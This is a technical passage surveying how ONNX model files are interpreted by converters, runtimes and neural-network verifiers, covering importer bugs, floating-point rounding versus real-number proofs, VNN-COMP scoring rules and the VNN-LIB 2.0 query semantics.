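The other hypothesis was that certain model structures cause failures. Jajal and colleagues took 1,761 real models that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and generated 3,544 artificial ones with *NNSmith* (2022), a tool that had already found ten bugs in PyTorch's exporter as a by-product of testing compilers. They converted the models, ran them in ONNX Runtime and compared the outputs with the original framework's. The outputs differed in 20 of the roughly 2,600 real conversions that ran and in 320 of the 1,244 artificial ones. Those 320 consisted of 220 of the 263 conversions from TensorFlow and 100 of the 981 from PyTorch.

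These figures depend heavily on what counts as different. The study used PyTorch's threshold of 10⁻⁷, but 32-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so an output in that range counts as a mismatch even if only its last binary digit is off. Some of the 320 may reflect wrong functions and others harmless rounding, and the study doesn't separate them.

The mismatched models used almost the same operators as the correct ones, so no single operator explains the mismatches. However, 312 of the 320 mismatched models contained at least one short sequence of operators that appeared in no correct model. These sequences may cause the mismatches, but the researchers did not test them in new models. For TensorFlow, they had only 43 correct models for comparison, so a harmless sequence could easily be missing from all of them. They also found that some copies of the language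 model T5 converted while others with the same architecture but different weights failed, and they could not work out why.

### Tests of optimisers and converters since 2025

Differential testing means running two versions of a model on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) applied it to the ONNX Optimizer, the ONNX project's own tool for simplifying graphs. The optimizer has 47 passes, each making one kind of change. The researchers optimised 130 models from ONNX's model collection and ran the original and optimised versions in ONNX Runtime. If the outputs differed, they repeated the test with one pass at a time to find which pass caused the difference.

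With the default passes, the optimiser crashed or produced an invalid model for 12 of the 130 models (9.2 percent). It changed the outputs of 34, including 28 of the 93 image classifiers. For the classifiers, it changed the lists of the five or ten most likely labels but never the top label. The researchers found 15 bugs, 14 of them new, and traced most of the 15 to 9 of the passes.

One faulty pass merges batch normalisation into the convolution before it. Batch normalisation turns a convolution's output z into γ(z − μ)/s + β, where all four constants are fixed after training. Since z = w·x + b, the pass can delete the normalisation node and give the convolution the weights γw/s and the bias γ(b − μ)/s + β. Over the real numbers, this leaves the function unchanged. In two models, the pass instead expanded the normalisation formula into several extra nodes, and the outputs changed. Merges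 of this kind are well suited to formal proof, and researchers have proved similar rewrites correct for the XLA compiler (discussed in a later section).

Another problem, found in most of the affected classifiers, was that the optimiser silently raised the version number of the file format from 3 to 4. Louloudakis and Rajan don't explain how this alters the outputs. They count every change in output as a fault, on the grounds that the optimiser doesn't touch numerical precision. That seems too strict, because even a correct merge changes where rounding happens, and rounding can swap two nearly tied labels near the bottom of a top-ten list. In six of the thirteen affected groups of models, the top-ten lists changed for 0.02 percent of inputs, or about one of the 5,500 images they used. The result for one version of the classifier ResNet-50 is harder to attribute to rounding, because its lists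 changed for 13 percent of inputs.

The latest results for complete converters are more reassuring, at least in 32-bit arithmetic. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier for ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, ExecuTorch and LiteRT. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions made the same decisions as PyTorch on all 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. The raw scores differed by up to 0.0045, or 45,000 times the threshold that Jajal and colleagues used, so some of these conversions would have failed by their standard.

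Conversion to 8-bit integers produces a different function by design, using a scale that the converter picks from a sample of inputs. A proof about the 32-bit file therefore does not by itself apply to the converted model. Four of the 14 recipes that Rane tested on images kept accuracy within one percentage point, but these four still changed between 2.4 and 4.1 percent of decisions. For ResNet-50 in ONNX Runtime, about 320 decisions changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.15 points because the conversion introduced 114 errors and corrected 102. Two conversions that used different samples of 256 images differed on 3.4 percent of decisions.

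Where accuracy held up, the changed decisions were mostly those in which the original model had barely preferred one label to another. Such inputs matter for verification because a counterexample only has to cross the boundary between two labels. Agreement on thousands of ordinary photographs is therefore better evidence that accuracy is preserved than that a proof still holds. Later processing can also amplify small differences in a network's output. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) describes an object detector whose outputs differed by less than 10⁻⁵ between processors, which was enough to reorder the candidate boxes and make a later step choose different ones.

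Testing also continues to find ordinary bugs. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) used automatically generated models to find a crash in TVM's ONNX importer, which has since been fixed, and a wrong result in ONNX Runtime's optimiser for Nvidia GPUs, which has not yet been confirmed.

### A convolution without its gaps

In September 2026 a user of software from the chip maker STMicroelectronics (ST) posted a small and complete example of an importer changing a model. DatTran (2026), in *ONNX importer ignores Conv dilations*, describes a one-layer network with an input of length 80, a kernel of length 3, a dilation of 4 and four positions of padding at each end. The dilation spreads the kernel's three elements over (3 − 1)·4 + 1 = 9 positions, so the output length should be

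80 + 4 + 4 − 9 + 1 = 80.

PyTorch and ONNX Runtime both return 80 values. ST's tool reported 86, the result of the same sum with a kernel that covers only 3 positions (80 + 4 + 4 − 3 + 1). The tool had added the correct padding but ignored the dilation. When DatTran gave it the same network in TensorFlow Lite's format, the length was correct, so the fault is in the ONNX importer.

The values are wrong as well. Away from the edges, the original layer combines x[i−4], x[i] and x[i+4], while the imported one combines x[i−4], x[i−3] and x[i−2]. In a stack of such layers the error adds up. If each layer has dilation d and d positions of padding at each end, its output should be as long as its input, but ST's importer makes it 2d − 2 longer. DatTran's full network has five of these layers:

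```
dilation             1    2    4    8    16
correct length      80   80   80   80    80
length in ST's tool 80   82   88  102   132
```

According to DatTran, the wrong shape was the only visible symptom. It appeared only because the file specified explicit padding. With automatic padding and a stride of 1, the output length would have been 80 for any dilation, and an importer that ignored the dilation throughout would have returned 80 plausible numbers.

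This is one user's report, and ST had not replied to it on the forum, but the arithmetic fits the explanation exactly. As the previous section noted, ONNX's page for Conv has no output-size formula for explicit padding, but no reading of the page allows a tool to ignore an attribute that the file sets. This also does not look like a declared limitation. ST's *MCU*, an operator list for a later version of the software, rules out non-default dilations for average pooling but mentions no such limit for Conv.

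ST does document a different departure from ONNX in the same list, the default axis for Hardmax. Hardmax puts a 1 at the largest entry along an axis and a 0 everywhere else. The default is the last axis in current ONNX opsets and axis 1 in ST's converter. For a 1 × 2 × 2 tensor with rows (1, 2) and (4, 3), ONNX's default gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and ST's gives (0, 0) and (1, 1). Anyone who reads the list can avoid the mismatch by setting the axis explicitly.

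### Bugs and permitted disagreements

The set M from the first section, which contains every function the definitions permit for a file, distinguishes these cases. A tool has a bug if the function it computes lies outside M. If two tools compute different members of M, they disagree but neither is wrong. By this test, ST's importer has a bug. The two answers to integer division before ONNX 1.21 were a permitted disagreement. Most differences in rounding are also permitted, because ONNX doesn't fix the order of additions.

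A differential test shows only that two programs differ on some input. To decide whether the difference is a fault, someone has to compare the result with the definition, and a vague definition may not settle the question. Louloudakis and Rajan used the optimiser's documentation to set aside two passes with known limitations, and treated everything else as a fault. Rane distinguishes between changes that follow from a documented setting and five converter defects, all of which stopped a model from converting or loading. Developers accepted the 200 reports in Jajal and colleagues' study as worth fixing, but the study's own conversion tests have no such check.

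Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, sorted causes more carefully, though for PyTorch models rather than ONNX files. They ran 87,840 artificial models on five makers' hardware. Outputs differed from Nvidia's for 0.2 percent of models on AMD, 0.4 percent on Intel, 5.1 percent on Huawei and 14.1 percent on a Mac. They then traced a sample of the differences to the first operator that diverged. Some came from bugs, such as a padding operator on the Mac that corrupted existing data when the padding was very large. Others came from operations with no defined result, such as dividing a positive integer by zero, which gave 4,294,967,295 on Nvidia, 0 on the Mac, and the original number plus one on AMD.

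An operator that reverses max pooling gave three different outputs over 10,000 identical runs on AMD's hardware when its list of positions contained repeats. In that case, there is no single function f_R to prove anything about. Wen and colleagues don't report how many differences fall into each group, so their percentages aren't bug rates.

In both cases, a proof may not apply to the model that someone actually runs. Of the three remedies in the first section, only a proof with a margin also works against a bug. The alternative is to fix the tool.

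### How verifiers read the file

Verifiers also have importers. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes one that translates an ONNX file into variables, linear equations and non-linear constraints such as maxima. The user adds constraints that describe a violation of the property, and Marabou searches for values that satisfy all the equations and constraints. If there are none, the property holds. After the translation, Marabou works with the constraints rather than the ONNX graph, and even reconstructs the network's layers from them.

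The verifier α,β-CROWN converts ONNX models to PyTorch instead. It uses Verified-Intelligence's *ONNX to PyTorch*, a modified version of an open-source importer that the verifier's developers maintain. The blog post *TorchONNX* explains that the original importer wraps the ONNX graph in a PyTorch model that executes the nodes one by one. auto_LiRPA, the library that calculates bounds on the outputs, then analyses the PyTorch graph. A network trained in PyTorch is therefore converted to ONNX and back by two separately written converters. The modified importer's documentation still warns of unexpected results for batches of more than one input, whereas Talmaj's *ONNX to PyTorch* now lists such batches as supported in the original.

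A mistake at this stage can pass every later check. Marabou can produce a certificate for some of its proofs, which a separate checker inspects. Take the two-operator network from the first section, y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The claim y ≤ 2.2 is false, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give 2.5. Now suppose that the importer loses the Add node. Marabou receives the equation

y − 2x₁ + x₂ = 0

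and looks for a solution with y ≥ 2.2. The left side is then at least 2.2 − 2 + 0 = 0.2, so there is no solution, and this short calculation is a valid certificate. The checker accepts it because the checker sees the constraints and not the file. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the importer as well as the checker. A correctness theorem for the importer would remove the need, but it requires the formal semantics that ONNX lacks.

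Verifiers have reported proofs of false properties because they misread an attribute. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains 26 small networks trained with 206 planted counterexamples that standard search methods could not find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so on networks with average pooling. The error came from auto_LiRPA, which both verifiers use and which always moved the pooling window by its own length. That is PyTorch's default, but ONNX's default is a step of 1, and a model can set any other step. The developers have since fixed the error.

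Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed the error, since they shared the faulty code. *DelBugV* (2023) settles disagreements between verifiers by running the network on the reported counterexample, but these two might not have disagreed. Running the imported model on sample inputs and comparing its outputs with ONNX Runtime's takes little effort and would immediately catch an importer like ST's. It would have missed this bug, because PyTorch executes the pooling correctly and only the code that calculates the bounds relied on the wrong assumption.

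## Proofs over real numbers about networks that run in floating point

Even if every operator in a file had one agreed formula over the real numbers, and every importer read it correctly, a proof about the file could still fail for the running network, because the runtime computes with rounded numbers. Verifiers typically assume exact real arithmetic instead. VNN-LIB 2.0, the subject of the next section, has a type called real for queries over exact real numbers.

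### A float32 tensor and an open sum

A tensor's element type, such as float32 (32-bit floating point), determines which numbers the tensor can hold, but not which of them a runtime must return for a sum. When MatMul or Conv adds many products, the type doesn't specify the order of the additions or the precision of the running total.

Runtimes use this freedom for speed. A GPU splits a long sum into parts, sums the parts in parallel and then adds the results, and the best split depends on the hardware. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), a paper on testing GPU code, therefore defines a correct implementation by its number formats and leaves the order of each sum open.

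Float32 can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but above that only every second one. The number 16,777,217 falls in a gap and rounds to 16,777,216. There are three ways to add 16777216, 1 and −16777216:

```
(16777216 + 1) − 16777216  =  16777216 − 16777216   =  0
(16777216 − 16777216) + 1  =  0 + 1                 =  1
(1 − 16777216) + 16777216  =  −16777215 + 16777216  =  1
```

We can turn this into a network with a MatMul whose weights are 16777216, 1 and −16777216, followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Let P be the condition that the first and third inputs equal 1 and the second, x, lies between 0.6 and 1, and let Q be the condition that the output is at least 0.5. Over the real numbers, the large terms cancel and the output is x, so Q holds with at least 0.1 to spare.

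A runtime that adds from left to right loses x to rounding in the first addition, so the sum is 0 for every permitted input. The ReLU leaves the 0 unchanged, and Q always fails. A runtime that cancels the large terms first returns x. One that starts with x − 16777216 returns 1, because that difference rounds to −16777215. The file allows all three results.

Training is unlikely to produce weights like these, and ordinary rounding errors are much smaller. But even a small error can change the network's answer when the input is near a decision boundary.

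### Robustness claims at the edge

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first paper to show systematically that rounding can make a verified claim false, though other researchers had already seen verifiers give occasional wrong answers. Jia and Rinard trained two small convolutional networks to resist small changes to their input, one on MNIST's handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. Their main target was MIPVerify, a verifier that turns the search for a harmful change into an optimisation problem for Gurobi, a commercial solver that computes in 64-bit floating point. The networks ran in 32-bit PyTorch with five different convolution routines, two for CPUs and three for an Nvidia GPU.

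Jia and Rinard used dimmed copies of test images, with the brightness chosen so that MIPVerify could just barely verify the network as robust. Near such a boundary, rounding can change the label. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five routines, for 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image within the permitted range that the network labelled differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The photographs accounted for 66 of the 82. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, did worst, failing in 32 of its 64 cases.

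The researchers looked for borderline images, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary verified ones. CROWN, a verifier whose looser bounds acted as a margin, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the dimmed copies. Jia and Rinard then built a network for which CROWN's claim failed too, in all five routines. CROWN merges some layers before it calculates and the runtime doesn't, so the two round differently, and Jia and Rinard designed the network so that this difference would invalidate the claim. The attack requires control over the weights.

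Jia and Rinard also considered a simple safety margin, such as verifying robustness to changes of up to 0.1 but claiming it only up to 0.09999. They rejected this because a network can magnify rounding errors by any factor, so the margin guarantees nothing.

The experiment mixes two sources of error because both MIPVerify and PyTorch round their calculations. When they disagree, MIPVerify's result may be wrong for the real-number network, or it may be correct for that network and wrong only for the PyTorch program.

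### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes two kinds of soundness. It calls a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs are true of the real-number network, even though the verifier computes in floating point, and practically sound if its proofs are true of every output the deployed network can produce. Those outputs depend on the deployment environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software and order of additions. If the order can vary between runs, the deployed network can produce different outputs for the same input.

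Verifiers commonly achieve theoretical soundness with interval arithmetic. They replace each number with an interval and round its lower end down and its upper end up. In the sum above, with x = 1, adding from left to right gives [16777216, 16777218] and then [0, 2]. The second interval contains the real answer, 1, and both floating-point answers. If the verifier cancels the large terms first, it gets [0, 0] and then [1, 1]. The interval [1, 1] is still correct for the real-number network, but it leaves out the 0 that a left-to-right runtime returns.

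The paper proves that such misses exist in every environment that allows the terms to be added in any order, and that the more refined methods in current verifiers have the same weakness. Sorting the terms doesn't fix this, because adding them from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest possible result.

To test actual tools, the researchers took a digit classifier trained for robustness and added small components that detect how the environment calculates a sum and, under some conditions, change the predicted labels. The altered networks classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in normal operation and 0.11 percent when triggered. The researchers tried three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which combined PyTorch or Flux (a library for the Julia language), a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. In PyTorch on the GPU, changing only the batch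 size from one to ten raised one network's accuracy from 0.11 percent to 98.11 percent.

They then gave the networks to eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, with the first 100 MNIST test images:

| What triggers the change | Environments where it appeared | Verifiers that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Order, easy case | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Order, harder case | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
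| Order, hardest case | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 32-bit or 64-bit precision | whenever the precision matched | 0 of 8 |

The paper attributes the four successes in the harder case to luck, for instance because a tool's intervals happened to be wide enough.

The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. In the hardest case, the verifiers missed a behaviour that a runtime could have but that no tested environment showed. The precision failures arose because the verifier and the network used different precisions, which a user who knows how the network will be deployed could avoid. The attack also assumes an adversary who supplies the network and knows something about where it will run. The paper does not estimate how often a theoretically sound proof fails in practice for honestly trained networks.

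### How a competition decides what the model is

The organisers of VNN-COMP have to settle conflicts between real-number proofs and floating-point runs every year. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. The organisers run the counterexample's input through ONNX Runtime and ignore the output the tool reported.

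On the three-weight network above, a real-number verifier would report a proof, and a rival could submit x = 1 as a counterexample. If ONNX Runtime added from left to right, the output would be 0, and the verifier would lose 150 points even though its proof is correct over the real numbers. If ONNX Runtime used another order, the rival would lose the 150 points instead.

Rounding became a visible problem in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, incorrect results in the main track rose from 62 to 495. Accepted proofs fell by the same number, 433, so the additional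 errors were all proofs rejected under the looser rule.

SobolBox, a tool that samples the network, accounted for 382 of them. Its developer describes its proofs as unsound in the next year's report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The other 51 came from four tools and may well have been right, because a point that comes within 10⁻⁶ of violating the property can overturn a proof under the looser rule even if the original property is true.

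Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for this reason. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the precondition exactly, and ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 computed the output on a CPU. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample could overturn other tools' proofs. If the output only came within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the counterexample still earned full points but did not overturn those proofs. For example, if the property is y ≥ 0.5 and ONNX Runtime returns 0.50005, a tool that reports a violation and a tool that reports a proof can both score 10.

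For counterexamples, the competition defines the model as the function that one version of ONNX Runtime computes on a CPU. This may not be a single function, because the CPU depended on the machine type each team chose. Proofs have no corresponding test, so a proof over the real numbers counts as correct unless another tool finds an input for which ONNX Runtime's output contradicts it. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference makes borderline decisions reproducible, but that these decisions still depend on the implementation.

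The main track in 2026 had 1,135 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool, produced 955 of them, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT produced 94, nnenum 58, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, 1. These totals combine wrong proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure how often rounding makes a proof wrong.

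### Covering every order of addition

One remedy is to prove the property for every order of operations that a runtime might use. In 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World* found no verifier that did this. Its authors suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard, in which case there is probably no efficient method.

A verifier could avoid the search by using a worst-case bound from numerical analysis, which Shi also describes. If a program adds n products xᵢyᵢ, its result differs from the exact sum by at most

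n·u / (1 − n·u) · Σ|xᵢyᵢ|,

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ for float32. The bound holds for any order, provided that n·u is below 1 and no number becomes too large or too small for the format. In the three-term example, the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵, so the bound is about 6. For x = 1 the verifier would obtain the interval from −5 to 7. It could not prove that the output is at least 0.5, which is the right outcome.

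Allowing for the worst-case rounding error widens the interval, so fewer proofs succeed. For a sum of 1,000 products of size at most 1, the bound is about 0.06, and later layers can enlarge it. Actual errors tend to grow with the square root of n rather than with n. Shi uses this to calculate tighter limits for tests, but a proof about all inputs cannot rely on those limits because they depend on a probabilistic model in which rounding errors average out to zero. At lower precision, the worst-case bound becomes useless with fewer terms. It breaks down at 256 terms if totals are kept in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with u = 2⁻⁸, but current GPU code usually keeps them in float32.

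The bound also applies only to implementations that perform the same additions in different orders. Winograd convolution computes different intermediate values, so it needs a separate analysis. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. PyRAT's developers partly do this by claiming floating-point soundness only on CPUs.

### Fixing the order

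The opposite remedy is to make every runtime use the same order of operations, precision and rounding. The result is then reproducible bit for bit, and the file denotes a single function. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval arithmetic is practically sound for a sum if it uses the runtime's order and number format.

Reproducibility alone does not make a proof over the real numbers hold in floating point. If every runtime added from left to right, every runtime would return 0 for the three-weight network, and the claim that its output is at least 0.5 would be false. The verifier has to follow the same fixed order. Its proof then applies only to that order, and a change to the runtime's arithmetic requires a new proof.

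A standard that fixed the order of arithmetic operations would limit how runtimes can optimise. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 successive steps, whereas adding them in pairs takes ten parallel rounds. The standard could prescribe the pairwise order, but the fastest order on a large GPU may be slow on a small processor. It would also have to exclude Winograd convolution or define it as a separate operator. Neither *No Soundness in the Real World* nor Jia and Rinard measure the loss of speed.

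Security researchers are also interested in bitwise-reproducible operators. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), from New York University and the company Gensyn AI, won the best poster award at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

### Computing with integers only

Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the totals fit. In 32-bit integers, 16777216 + 1 − 16777216 is always 1. It is easy to check whether totals fit, since a signed 32-bit integer can hold the sum of at least 131,071 products of signed 8-bit numbers. If the arithmetic caps totals at the largest available value, the result can depend on the order of operations. With 8-bit numbers capped at 127, (127 + 1) − 1 is 126, but 127 + (1 − 1) is 127.

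CVM-Runtime executes networks that use only integers, and its *Operator Math Formalization* defines the operators with formulas. One version of the code follows the formulas closely, while the versions for CPUs and Nvidia GPUs may calculate in any way that gives the same result. The convolution formula specifies the points that ONNX's Conv page leaves open: the kernel isn't flipped, the padding is filled with zeros, and the output size accounts for dilation.

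To scale numbers down, CVM-Runtime divides by a power of two, rounds to the nearest integer with halves rounded up (−1.5 becomes −1), and clips the result to a stated range. Its max pooling also defines a result for the empty window that caused trouble in ONNX. The formula treats positions outside the input as the smallest 32-bit integer, so an empty window returns −2,147,483,648.

A specification can use integers and still be inexact. The printed convolution formula sums over kernel positions 0 to KH, where KH is the kernel's height, but the last position is KH − 1. The division operator is defined only by the word "divide", which leaves the same gap that ONNX's Div had before release 1.21.

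The main drawback, as with the 8-bit conversions in the previous section, is that the integer network is a different function from the original. Developers therefore have to verify the integer network itself, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had done much less work on training and verifying such networks.

Jia and Rinard also suggest a compromise that keeps floating-point hardware. If all activations (the values passed between layers) are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the rounding error is below half of s₀s₁, the runtime can remove it by rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/16, this works for errors below 1/512. The network loses precision, and the method still needs a proven bound on the error, though a loose bound is enough.

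### What a test tolerance can justify

Developers also allow for rounding when they test a GPU kernel (the routine that executes an operator, not a convolution's filter). They compare its output with a reference and accept differences up to some tolerance. That tolerance may not be a safe choice for the ε in the first section's argument for proofs with a margin.

*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) shows how arbitrary these tolerances can be. For each operator and number format, Sarkar recorded the largest error in each test of a correct kernel and set the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. This lowered the tolerance for a 16-bit attention kernel from 0.05 to about 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. Across seven faulty kernels, the new tolerances detected 2,034 of 2,467 faulty cases, up from 1,805, but they also rejected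 20 of 1,882 correct cases, where the old tolerances had rejected none.

A calibrated tolerance cannot serve as ε, because in those 20 cases correct kernels had errors that exceeded it. The old, looser tolerances held in all 1,882 cases, but only on the inputs tested and on one model of GPU. A tolerance can support the claim that a kernel behaved as expected on a set of tests, and a tighter tolerance makes that claim more informative. The error budget in the helicopter study, discussed later, is also based on measurements of a finite dataset.

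A single tolerance also fits some inputs badly. The rounding error of a sum depends on the size of its terms, so it can be large compared with the result when the terms nearly cancel. For one normalisation kernel, Shi found that correct implementations needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on nearly degenerate ones. Shi's tool therefore calculates limits for each output from the actual input and the number formats. On one GPU it detected 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and it raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct code.

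By default, these limits use the probabilistic model of rounding. The tool also has a worst-case mode, which covers every permitted order of addition under stated assumptions about the hardware. A proof with a margin needs a worst-case bound ε that holds for every input that satisfies P, but the tool calculates its bound for one input at a time.

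## VNN-LIB 2.0: a query language that leaves the model's meaning open

The developers of a real-number verifier and the organisers of VNN-COMP, who check counterexamples with ONNX Runtime, choose different meanings for an ONNX file. Until recently, VNN-LIB had no notation for recording such a choice in the query. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a version that has one, and Roy and colleagues published the theory behind it in May 2026. They define what a query means for any model format, provided that someone else defines what the models mean.

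### Version 1.0 and its four faults

VNN-COMP has used VNN-LIB since its second edition. A query in version 1.0 is a list of assertions that together describe a counterexample. Names beginning with X stand for elements of the network's input, and names beginning with Y for elements of its output. The first section's two-operator network computes y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, and the claim was that y ≤ 3 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. As a query, this becomes:

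```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (> Y0 3.0))
```

The last line negates the claim, and whoever writes the query has to work out that negation by hand. If some input makes all three lines true, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. Here the output never exceeds 2.5, so the query is unsatisfiable and the claim holds.

Roy and colleagues find four faults in this language. It has no formal syntax, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accept incompatible variants.

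It also lacks expressivity, since a query can refer to only one network with one input tensor and one output tensor. People got around such limits by changing the network. The benchmark LinearizeNN, which Ladner and colleagues describe, compares the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller with a linear function of its input. Its network has an extra connection that carries the input through to the output and an extra layer that computes the linear function. The network in ml4acopf, a benchmark about electricity grids, includes sines and cosines because VNN-LIB could not express them. In both cases the verifier examines a file that nobody would deploy. Roy and colleagues raise the same objection to merging several networks into one, and add that a verifier can't reuse its bounds across copies of a network once they are merged.

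The third fault is the lack of a type system. The query above does not specify whether X0 is a real number or a 32-bit number, so each verifier's developers decide. The fourth is the lack of a formal semantics, which the first section discussed.

### Why SMT-LIB has an easier task

VNN-LIB 1.0 took its notation from SMT-LIB, the common language of SMT solvers, which decide whether logical formulas about numbers and other data have a solution. SMT-LIB has had a precise definition for years. An SMT-LIB version of the same query looks like this:

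```
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (= y (+ (- (* 2.0 x1) x2) 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x2) (<= x2 1.0)))
(assert (> y 3.0))
```

The fourth line encodes the whole network. SMT-LIB defines Real, + and \*, so the text contains everything a solver needs, and two correct solvers cannot give conflicting answers.

VNN-LIB leaves that line out and relies on a separate ONNX file. Roy and colleagues defend this choice because it lets a verifier work on the file that the product will run, rather than on a transcription of it. The drawback is that the query's meaning now depends on MatMul and Add, which ONNX doesn't define formally. ONNX also keeps revising its operators, so if the VNN-LIB standard included a semantics for ONNX, it would need a new version for every ONNX release.

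### The network theory Ψ

Roy and colleagues therefore collect everything that VNN-LIB needs from a model format into what they call a network theory, written Ψ. VNN-LIB itself fixes the general form of types. A shape is a list of natural numbers, a tensor type is an element type with a shape, and a model type lists the tensor types of the inputs and outputs. The author of Ψ defines the rest:

| Part | What the author of Ψ has to define |
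|---|---|
| Syntax | The element types, such as float64 and int32 |
| | How the format represents tensors |
| | How it represents models (for ONNX, the .onnx file) |
| | How to refer to the output of any node in a model |
| | Which of these outputs are the model's final outputs, and in what order |
| Typing | When a written number belongs to an element type (1.1 should be a float64 but not an int32) |
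| | When a tensor has a given element type and shape |
| | When a model has given input and output types |
| | When a model contains a node output with a given name and type |
| | When two models are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same graph but possibly different weights |
| Semantics | The set of values that each element type stands for |
| | The mathematical tensor that each stored tensor stands for |
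| | The function by which a model computes each node output |
| | Comparison and arithmetic on tensors |

Most of these entries are routine. The difficult one is the function for each node output, ⟦m⟧(u), where m is a model and u refers to an output of one of its nodes. Defining it requires answering every question from the section on ONNX's documentation, including whether Conv flips its kernel and where the last pooling window starts.

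The author must define this function for intermediate outputs as well as final ones, because queries in version 2.0 can constrain hidden layers. A change to a file can therefore preserve the final output and still invalidate a query. For example, merging batch normalisation into the convolution before it preserves the final output over the real numbers but removes the convolution's own result from the graph, so a query that mentions this result no longer matches the file.

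The last entry, arithmetic, concerns the query rather than the model. Ψ defines the plus sign in an assertion separately from the operator Add, and the definition does not require the two to agree. Roy and colleagues treat many such matters as expectations. For instance, they write that a theory would be expected to accept the number 1 as both a float64 and an int32, but that the definition does not require this.

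Nothing in the list is specific to ONNX. In principle somebody could write a Ψ for PyTorch's own files and use VNN-LIB with those.

### A query from declaration to truth value

Take a model that adds its input to itself in 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127. Its ONNX graph has a single node, Y = Add(X, X). The claim is that an input of 0 or more never gives a negative output. In version 2.0 the query is:

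```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network double
  (declare-input  X int8 [1])
  (declare-output Y int8 [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0))
(assert (<  Y[0] 0))
```

The declaration names the network and states the types of its inputs and outputs, but it does not name a model file, which the user supplies when starting the verifier. The names X and Y need not occur in the file, since the verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order. A developer can therefore re-export a model under new names without rewriting its queries. But if an exporter swaps two inputs of the same type and shape, the query still fits the file and constrains the wrong inputs.

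The type checker first builds a context, a table of the declared networks, and then checks each assertion against it. X[0] has type int8 because the context contains an int8 tensor X of length 1 and the index 0 is within bounds. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, so the literal 0 must also be an int8, which the checker looks up in Ψ. Comparing X[0] with 0.5 should fail this check.

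Next, the checker compares the file with the declaration. If the file contains a float32 model, the query does not apply to it and the verifier has to reject the pair. Version 1.0 queries could not state the intended type, so a checker had nothing to compare the file with.

**Environment.** Let μ be the user's assignment of files to network names, and let σ be a candidate input, say X = [100]. The environment Δ records the value of every declared variable for this candidate. For the input it is simply the value in σ. For the output, it is the result of the model's function:

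Δ(X) = [100] and Δ(Y) = ⟦m⟧(u)([100]),

where m is the file that μ assigns to *double* and u is its only final output. If a query declares several networks, the environment contains the variables of all of them.

**Truth value.** Each assertion is now either true or false. The first compares 100 with 0, and the second compares the value of Y[0] with 0, both by Ψ's definition of comparison. The query as a whole, with declarations N and assertions A, means

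⟦q⟧(μ) = ∃σ. ⋀ ⟦a⟧(Δ(N, μ, σ)), where a runs over A.

In words, there is an input for which every assertion is true. The query is satisfiable if such an input exists and unsatisfiable otherwise. Every part of the formula has an exact definition except the parts that come from Ψ.

### Two theories and two answers

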